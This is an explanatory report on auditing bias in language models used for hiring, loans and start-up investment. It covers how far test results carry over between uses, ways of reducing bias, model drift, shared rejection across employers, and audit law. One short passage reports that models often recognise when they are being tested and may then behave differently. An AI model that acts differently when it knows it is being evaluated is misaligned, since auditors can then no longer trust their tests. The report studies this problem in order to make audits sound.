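These totals overstate the amount of independent evidence, because several effects come from versions of the same test, such as changing the applicant's pronouns and changing the first name. Results also vary between tasks within a single model. In the table, only three of the seven models favoured women in all three tasks, and only one favoured minority applicants in all three. Some gaps may only mean that a model mentioned the attribute openly, since the program excluded those cases. Even so, an auditor who found that Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women in hiring would have been wrong to predict an unmentioned preference in its loan decisions.

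The three tasks are also close relatives. Each asks for a yes or a no about one person described in a structured profile, and the hiring task used a single software job. Influences other than race and gender were less stable. A preference for formal writing appeared only in loan decisions, and a preference for Spanish speakers only in hiring. (By contrast, the preference of models that screen start-ups held across business sectors.)

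Results did not always carry over when Arcuschin and colleagues ran their program on models that earlier studies had tested. It detected no significant demographic bias in the decisions of Gemma 2 9B, although the earlier study had found bias in debates and career advice. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it found six significant biases in English, one in Arabic and none in Russian. *Discrimination by LLMs*, however, reports broadly consistent patterns across languages, including similar results in Dutch. An English result may therefore help predict a Dutch one, but it would be a poor basis for a claim about Arabic.

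A model's result for one attribute can give some indication of its result for another. Across the models that Gao and colleagues tested, those that favoured Black applicants tended to favour women too. But Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap, at 5.8 points, and no significant racial gap. Results also differed within a model family. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black applicants by three points, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant racial gap.

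### Fixes that work in several tasks

A method for reducing bias can work across tasks even when bias test results on one task don't predict results on another. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to score the fairness of each step in another model's reasoning. They generated about 255,000 reasoning steps from BBQ questions and had GPT-4o mini label each one as biased or unbiased. Its labels matched human labels on 75% of a sample, compared with 88% agreement between people.

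To make a decision, a language model writes out 32 separate lines of reasoning, each ending in an answer, and the small model gives each line an average fairness score $r_k$. The answers then vote with weights

$$w_k = \frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

where a smaller $\tau$ gives fairness more influence. In one example, a line of reasoning that treated a defendant's race as irrelevant scored 0.93, and one that cited the reoffending rates of Black men scored 0.70. With $\tau = 0.2$, the first vote counts about three times as much as the second.

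The researchers trained the scorer once and used it on three tasks, covering four attributes.

| Task | Attribute | Reported reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether defendants will reoffend | Race | 25% to 75%, for false positives |
| Detecting toxic comments | Religion and sexual orientation | Up to 40% |
| Identifying occupations from biographies | Gender | More than 20% |

This worked without a significant loss of accuracy, perhaps because openly prejudiced reasoning looks much the same in a court case as in a quiz question. Auditors can therefore reuse a tool for finding such reasoning in new settings, but they can't assume that the results will carry over. The gap between comments mentioning Christians and Muslims started above 60 points and remained large. When the researchers replaced a Llama model with Mistral 7B, one of the two gaps in the court task was larger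 than under an ordinary majority vote, while the other was smaller. They could find this out only by testing that model on that task.

Hall and colleagues' scorer can also assess only what a model writes. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or gender changed. Its reasoning never mentioned either attribute, so the scorer would have found nothing to penalize.

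Karvonen and Marks therefore changed the model's internal calculations. Using the short invented scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues, they compared the model's average internal state for two groups, such as Black and white applicants, and took the difference as a direction $u$. Whenever the model processed a new text, they adjusted its internal state $v$ to

$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$$

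where $\langle v, u\rangle$ measures how far the state lies along that direction and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. The model then has the same neutral value along this direction whoever the applicant is. The method reduced the gaps on real résumés to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than one. It also worked when the only cue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college.

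This is good evidence that these models represent race in a similar way in an invented scenario and a real résumé. It also helps explain why simple tests fail, since a model may recognise an applicant's race in both settings even if race affects its decision in only one. The researchers tested the method only on hiring, and it requires access to the model's internals, which employers usually lack when they rent a model from a provider.

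### Agents, memory and recognising a test

Language models increasingly work as agents, taking a series of actions such as searching for candidates, opening their profiles and drafting invitations. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that small shifts can compound across these actions. Suppose an agent makes four cuts in a row, and each one keeps 50% of one group and 47% of another. Each cut satisfies the 80% rule, with a ratio of 0.94. After four cuts, 6.25% of the first group and 4.88% of the second remain, and the ratio is 0.78, which fails the rule. An auditor who tests only single decisions therefore can't assume that the whole agent passes. Zollo and colleagues include agents in the uses that fairness tests should cover, but their own experiments cover only conversations.

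When a chatbot remembers past conversations, an attribute cue can come from outside the request. A user who once talked about going to a mosque may later ask for career advice without mentioning religion. Eloundou and colleagues tested this in a limited way by storing different names in ChatGPT's memory. A test that starts with an empty memory can't rule out a disparity among people who have used the chatbot for a year, so the auditor should repeat some requests with invented histories that differ only in the cue.

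Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and the current models that Vohra and Ravikiran questioned usually did. Realistic details might bring back disparities partly because they make a prompt look less like a test, but the experiments by Karvonen and Marks can't separate this from other effects of those details. An employer can make a test harder to recognise by mixing altered copies of real applications with ordinary ones in the deployed system, while keeping the copies out of the hiring process.

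### When a new use needs a new test

These studies support a working rule based on how two uses differ.

| What differs | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Decision type | Yes-or-no screening becomes ranking, retrieval or writing summaries | Run a new test |
| Input form | Short profiles become full résumés, speech or long conversations, or the attribute cue changes | Run a new test |
| Instructions or settings | The employer adds a company description or a stricter cut-off, or removes names | Run a new test |
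| Language or country | An English-language screener starts receiving applications in Arabic | Run a new test |
| Mix of people | The same job attracts more qualified women than before | Calculate how far the gap could move, then check a sample |
| Subject only | Warehouse jobs become office jobs, with everything else the same | Test a sample of neighbouring cells |

Removing names from résumés needs testing, even though it may look safe. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with and without names and found that some models scored the named versions lower and others scored them higher. One model gave higher scores only to women's names, and only for a human resources job. In that case, removing names would lower women's scores and leave men's unchanged.

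Auditors should be more cautious about generalising from good results than from bad ones. If a model favours women in hiring, the employer has reason to suspect that it will also favour them in promotions. An employer who finds no gap in hiring learns much less about promotions, because Karvonen and Marks made gaps appear by changing only a few lines of a prompt.

A neighbouring cell differs from a tested cell in only one or two details. Suppose the employer has tested its screener on warehouse jobs and wants to use it for eight other kinds of job, each with five slightly different sets of instructions, which makes 40 neighbouring cells. The employer could test ten of them at random. If eight of the 40 had a serious disparity, the sample would include at least one of those eight 92% of the time. If only two did, the chance would be 44%, so the employer should again pick the highest-stakes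 cells by hand. The 40 cells should include some that change both the job and the instructions. In the experiments with Meta's details, asking for reasoning removed the gap and a stricter cut-off brought it back, and an auditor who changed only one detail at a time could have missed that.

With matched pairs that disagree 10% of the time, each of the ten tests needs about 530 pairs to detect a five-point gap after a correction for ten comparisons. The employer can then use the spread of the results to predict the untested cells. Suppose the ten gaps average one point in favour of men, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the true gaps vary by roughly

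$$\sqrt{2.5^2 - 1.4^2} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}$$

An untested cell would then probably have a gap between six points in favour of men and four in favour of women. An employer with a three-point limit could not assume its warehouse result held for the other 30 cells and would have to test each one it wanted to use. If the ten results varied by only the 1.4 points expected from chance, the likely range would be zero to two points in favour of men. The employer could then reasonably use the screener for the other jobs too.

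## Who should audit, and when an audit must be repeated

An employer that tests its own résumé screener knows the jobs, the applicants and the instructions given to the model. But it usually rents the model from a provider, so it can't see how the model was built and may not notice when it changes. The provider knows how it built the model and when it changed it, but may not know that anyone uses it for hiring. Neither can see when ten employers in a row turn down the same applicant.

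### Dividing the work

Raman and colleagues propose that providers and deployers have duties to gather and share information. They don't ask them to guarantee fair outcomes, because the right outcome depends on how the AI is used.

Raman and colleagues want providers to study how their choices during development affect fairness later. A provider should find out which biases survive fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), what kind of fine-tuning reduces them, and whether its safeguards hold when users try to break them. A provider that can't afford this research should disclose enough for outsiders to do it. They don't ask for every trace of bias to be removed, because a model that could no longer process racist language might be useless for finding the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of some races from buying a home.

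Providers should also disclose whom they supply and for what purpose. If a bank's chatbot treats groups differently, the cause could be the model, the bank's changes to it, or a use for which neither is suited. Without a record of who supplied what, the provider and the bank can blame each other. Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so Raman and colleagues would let providers give it to regulators or certifiers instead of publishing it.

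Deployers know more about the people affected. They should disclose which groups their users belong to and what people use the system for. They should also disclose how the system stores and uses what it learns about each person, which helps outsiders distinguish personalisation from stereotyping. For example, a tutoring system personalises when it remembers a pupil's mistakes with fractions, but stereotypes when it simplifies its explanations because of her name. Data about users' groups can be dangerous, so deployers could give it to auditors and agencies without publishing it. Deployers should then test the system in the setting where they use it.

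### Eight kinds of evaluation

Raman and colleagues classify evaluations by whether they happen before or after release, whether they use invented or real data, and whether the company or an outsider runs them. They give an example of each of the eight combinations.

| Evaluation | What it involves | Stage | Data | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of test questions | Before | Invented | Company |
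| Bug bounty | Rewards for people who find faults | Before | Invented | Outsiders |
| Historical data | Past cases run through the new system | Before | Real | Company |
| Compliance audit | A check against stated rules | Before | Real | Outsiders |
| Simulation | Invented cases run through the live system | After | Invented | Company |
| Public red teaming | Members of the public try to provoke harmful answers | After | Invented | Outsiders |
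| A/B testing | Different users get different versions | After | Real | Company |
| Incident reporting | People report harm they have noticed | After | Real | Outsiders |

The examples fit their places in the table only loosely. For instance, the table assigns benchmarks to the company, but independent researchers wrote BBQ. The classification is more useful for finding gaps in an audit. An employer that has tested its screener only on matched pairs before launch has no evidence about real applicants. It could also test the screener on past applications before launch, then compare two versions on incoming ones.

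Incident reports miss harms that nobody notices, so Raman and colleagues also want audits that look for patterns of unequal treatment without waiting for complaints.

Inside and outside auditors also have different weaknesses. A company's staff may hesitate to publish a result that hurts sales. Outsiders have less reason to hesitate, but they have much less access. Eloundou and colleagues could study how users' names affect ChatGPT's responses only because OpenAI gave them access to its users' prompts. Raman and colleagues want outside auditors to have legal protection and access to the systems they examine.

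### The case for heavier duties on providers

One provider may supply thousands of deployers, all of whom benefit if it finds and removes an unfair preference in its model. If each deployer has to find the preference alone, many will repeat the same work and some won't look. Providers also have access to the model's internals, which Karvonen and Marks needed for their method of reducing gaps in hiring. But the same study gives a good reason to keep some duties with deployers, because the gaps it found appeared only after the researchers added details about a particular employer.

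Small deployers can't do as much auditing as large ones. Suppose a firm receives 60 applications a year, half from men and half from women. Detecting a five-point gap takes about 1,570 applicants per group, so the firm would need about 52 years of applications. It could use matched pairs instead, but someone would have to write and check them.

Legal compliance adds to the cost by an estimated €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, according to European Commission figures cited in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). A deployer that turns someone else's general system into a high-risk one takes on a provider's duties, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). A small firm that writes a few instructions to make a chatbot screen applicants could therefore face obligations meant for software companies, though the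 2026 amendment to the Act simplifies some duties for smaller organisations (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*).

Raman and colleagues warn that badly designed rules would entrench the largest companies, which can most easily afford to comply. They would scale duties to the deployer's resources and to the severity of the harm, the number of people it reaches, the groups it affects and whether people can avoid the system. These considerations can conflict, since a clinic with three doctors has few resources but its drafts can miss an emergency as easily as a large hospital's. The provider or a trade association could write one set of test messages for all such clinics, and each clinic could run them with its own instructions. Small deployers could also pool their counts, as in the Auditopus experiments.

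### Rejection by every employer

Dividing the work between one provider and one deployer still misses harm that builds up across deployers. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same five employers, each of which rejects half of them. If the employers decide independently, about 31 people will be rejected by all five. If all five use the same model in the same way and it always gives the same answer, 500 will be. Each employer's own audit would give the same results in both cases.

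*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied this with records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games. The records cover about 3.4 million people, 4.2 million applications and 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. It then recommended applicants whose results resembled the employees'. It reused each person's results for 330 days, so one bad performance carried over to every application they made in that period.

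Ten percent of people who applied to four positions got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If every position had rejected that share independently, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. When the researchers used each position's actual rejection rate instead, they also found more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce.

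Bommasani and colleagues contrasted this with an earlier experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was about what would be expected if the companies decided independently. The contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kline and colleagues designed their fictional applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would be rejected everywhere even if every employer used a separate recruiter. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability and acknowledge that this limits their finding.

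A simulation partly addresses the objection. The researchers ran 939 of the applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and even the least successful person got recommendations from 52 of them. So by the models' standards, nobody in the sample was unsuitable for every job. But people don't apply for every job. When the simulated applicants applied only to positions connected to their real choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of universal rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

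Pooling the same records across positions can hide a racial disparity. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which satisfies the 80% rule. But 10.6% of the positions with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, and those positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives 26% as a share of applicants, but the paper's figure is a share of applications.) The corresponding figures for Asian applicants were 5.3% and 14.7%. These disparities occurred even though pymetrics tried to remove them from each model. Only 40% of applicants had stated their race, so the researchers expect the true totals to be higher.

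These were small models trained on game results, and a language model that reads résumés may behave differently. Its answers vary from run to run, which could give a borderline applicant a second chance, but a stable preference would still affect the applicant at every employer that used the model. An auditor could test for this by sending the same invented applications to many employers' systems, but would first need to know which employers share a model. This is a good reason for providers to disclose whom they supply. Bommasani and colleagues also want regulators to obtain vendors' records and legislators to consider requiring access for researchers.

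### One audit, run three times

Using different providers would protect applicants only if their models had different preferences. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, found one preference that nearly all the tested models shared. The study also shows how quickly an audit can go out of date.

Facchini ran an audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls in all. Models from five providers read a start-up pitch and a profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. The founders differed in gender, origin (signalled by 36 names from six groups) and university. Half had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the others the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. Each model judged each of the 216 profiles 25 times per pitch.

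The main measure was the gap in average investment divided by the standard deviation of the amounts:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{elite}} - \bar{x}_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

On the first pitch, founders from elite universities got more money in all 16 runs. In October 2026, Facchini tested six models on six pitches, from logistics software to health care, and this premium was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini doesn't claim that the premium is unfair, since education is not a protected attribute and an investor might have reasons to value it. The premium suited the study because it was large and common enough to follow over time.

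Providers retired two of the four models in the first audit within a year, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used to access it.

| Model in September 2025 | Premium | What happened to it | Successor | Successor's premium in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | €16,950 | Kept its name; premium fell to €12,966 | GPT-5.6 Sol | €24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €32,141 | Google shut it down | Gemini 3.7 Flash | €21,051 |
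| DeepSeek-V3.1 | €31,421 | Its host withdrew it | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | €75,055 |
| Mistral Large, 2024 version | €24,084 | Mistral retired it | Mistral Large, 2025 version | €19,691 |

GPT-4.1 received the same prompts both times, but $d$ fell from 0.47 to 0.37. The drop is statistically significant if each call is treated as independent evidence, but not under the safer assumption that only the 36 founder names are independent. The evidence that the model's behaviour changed is stronger when all nine measured effects are tested together ($p = 0.005$). For example, an advantage for French names over white American ones disappeared. Facchini can't tell why the behaviour changed, partly because the 2025 records don't confirm which model answered.

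A fixed measure can miss a bias that changes form, as happened with DeepSeek and its successor. The older model funded elite founders seven percentage points more often than others, and the newer one funded them 33 points more often. But among founders who got funding, the gap in the amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who had agreed in 2025 to track only the size of investments would have reported a large improvement.

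An auditor should report the raw gap as well as a standardised measure such as $d$, because the standardised measure can mislead on its own. Mistral's $d$ rose from 0.23 to 0.51 between the older and newer models, although the gap in euros fell slightly, because the newer model's amounts varied much less.

Facchini attributes the persistence of the premium to the models' similar training data, which record decades of investors rewarding elite degrees. A new model is trained on much the same data, so the preference can outlast any one model. However, the measurement describes only the model tested on a particular day. Someone with the 2025 results could have predicted that the successor models would favour elite founders, but not by how much or in which part of the decision.

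The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it, and Facchini developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data. It also shouldn't be extended to every bias. The advantage for French names did not last, and Gao and colleagues found that the racial preference in hiring decisions made by OpenAI's models changed direction between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

### When to repeat the audit

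Facchini proposes repeating an audit when the model changes instead of on a fixed date. Deployers should run a new audit when a provider announces that it will retire or redirect a model, or when the technical fingerprint that some providers attach to answers changes. They should choose a fixed version where one exists, record which model answered each request, and save the exact prompts and scoring rules. Otherwise nobody can tell a change in the model from a change in the test. An organisation that runs a downloaded model on its own computers controls the model, so its audit can remain valid for longer.

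For rented models, this plan depends on warnings that providers don't reliably give. OpenAI and Mistral both say they give six months' notice before retiring ordinary models, but both gave three months in the cases Facchini checked. Anthropic states 60 days, and Google states no period for stable models. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same. In October 2026, Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed this in a changelog but not in the answers themselves. Facchini wants every answer to identify the model version that produced it, and wants contracts or laws to require notice of changes.

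Auditing a family of successive models could show which preferences tend to persist. This would help a regulator decide what to look for, but an employer would still need figures for the model it uses.

Some changes are unannounced, so deployers also need a regular check. The premium from Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under the same name and settings, and with only one repeat Facchini couldn't tell a real change from ordinary variation. An employer could rerun the same matched pairs every month. If 10% of pairs disagree, detecting a five-point change between two runs takes about 630 pairs in each, twice as many as detecting a five-point gap in one run, because both runs contain chance error. Twelve such checks at the 5% level could raise the chance of at least one false alarm to as much as 46%, so an alarm should lead to a larger test before anyone concludes that the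 model has changed.

The deployer's own changes, such as new instructions or a stricter cut-off, also call for a new test, even if the model is identical.

### What the law requires

The main laws cover very different cells.

| Law | Uses | People | Attributes | Duty to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Assessing candidates for hiring or promotion | Candidates for jobs tied to an office in the city | Sex, race or ethnicity, and their combinations | Independent audit within the past year |
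| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Eight areas, including employment, education and credit | People affected in the EU | Those in EU discrimination law | Risk management and monitoring, for most of these systems from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | None in particular | None in particular | None listed | Documentation; risk evaluations for the most capable models |
| US Title VII | Employment | Workers and applicants | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | No audit, but possible liability for disparities |

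New York City's Local Law 144 sets a fixed interval for repeating audits. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* says that employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within one year. DCWP's official answers to common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), add that the auditor must calculate each group's selection or scoring rate and its ratio to the most favoured group's rate. The auditor may leave out any category with less than 2% of the data. The employer must publish a summary of the audit, but Local Law 144 doesn't require any action if the results are bad, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

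The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for the audit. The auditor can't work for either of them or have a direct financial interest in them, but the city keeps no list of approved auditors. The law doesn't apply to searching a résumé bank for people who haven't applied for a job, so it wouldn't require an audit if an employer used an embedding model to decide whom to invite to apply.

Employers normally have to use records of real decisions, which avoids some problems of invented applicants but creates others. If a model had no gap for six months and a six-point gap for the next six, after its provider changed it, a year of records would show a gap of about three points. Several employers may also combine their records, even if they hire for different kinds of job. This kind of pooling hid disparities in the pymetrics data, and Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to examine each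 position separately.

The New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). WilmerHale, another law firm, expects the department to become more aggressive (*Don’t Try This in New York City*, 2026).

The EU has postponed the main requirements of its AI Act. The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amendment moved the duties for most stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and the remaining deadlines to August 2028. The duties themselves, including risk management, data governance and human oversight, remain. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen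 Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mostly delayed the Act and left it too demanding.

A résumé screener falls under the employment rules. A mathematics tutor that only explains fractions probably isn't high-risk, but one that grades pupils could be. Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is on the Act's high-risk list, but a system that drafts replies for doctors may count as high-risk only if it qualifies as a medical device. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them throughout their lifetime and repeat the formal assessment after a substantial modification. But the company that sells a screener may not know that its supplier has changed the underlying model, and Facchini found no notice period in the Act for such changes.

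Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and report serious incidents. Mills notes that the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. None of these rules requires a comparison between groups in any particular use. Raman and colleagues object that the accompanying code of practice prioritizes serious incidents over the accumulated effects of biased answers.

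The US federal government has turned against disparate-impact claims, which challenge a practice for its unequal results without proof of intent to discriminate. Executive Order 14281 directed agencies in 2025 to give such cases low priority, and federal officials argued in a June 2026 memo that enforcing the doctrine contradicts Title VII, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026). An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring their own cases. Mills describes *Mobley v. Workday*, a case testing whether the vendor of a hiring tool can face discrimination claims. American civil rights law has usually held the deployer liable, but Zollo and colleagues cite recent court decisions suggesting that developers may be liable too.

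Some states have gone the other way. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination rules, including those on disparate impact, to automated decisions. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. California's regulators have since scrutinized hiring tools more closely, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

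Even New York's law, which requires a yearly audit, covers few groups. In the earlier example, the values of the five attributes form 2,519 groups for one use in one language. With three values for sex and five for race, a New York audit would cover 23 of them (eight defined by sex or race alone and 15 by both). The law would not require the employer to test age, disability or religion, and it would not apply to the hospital's patient messages or the school's tutor.
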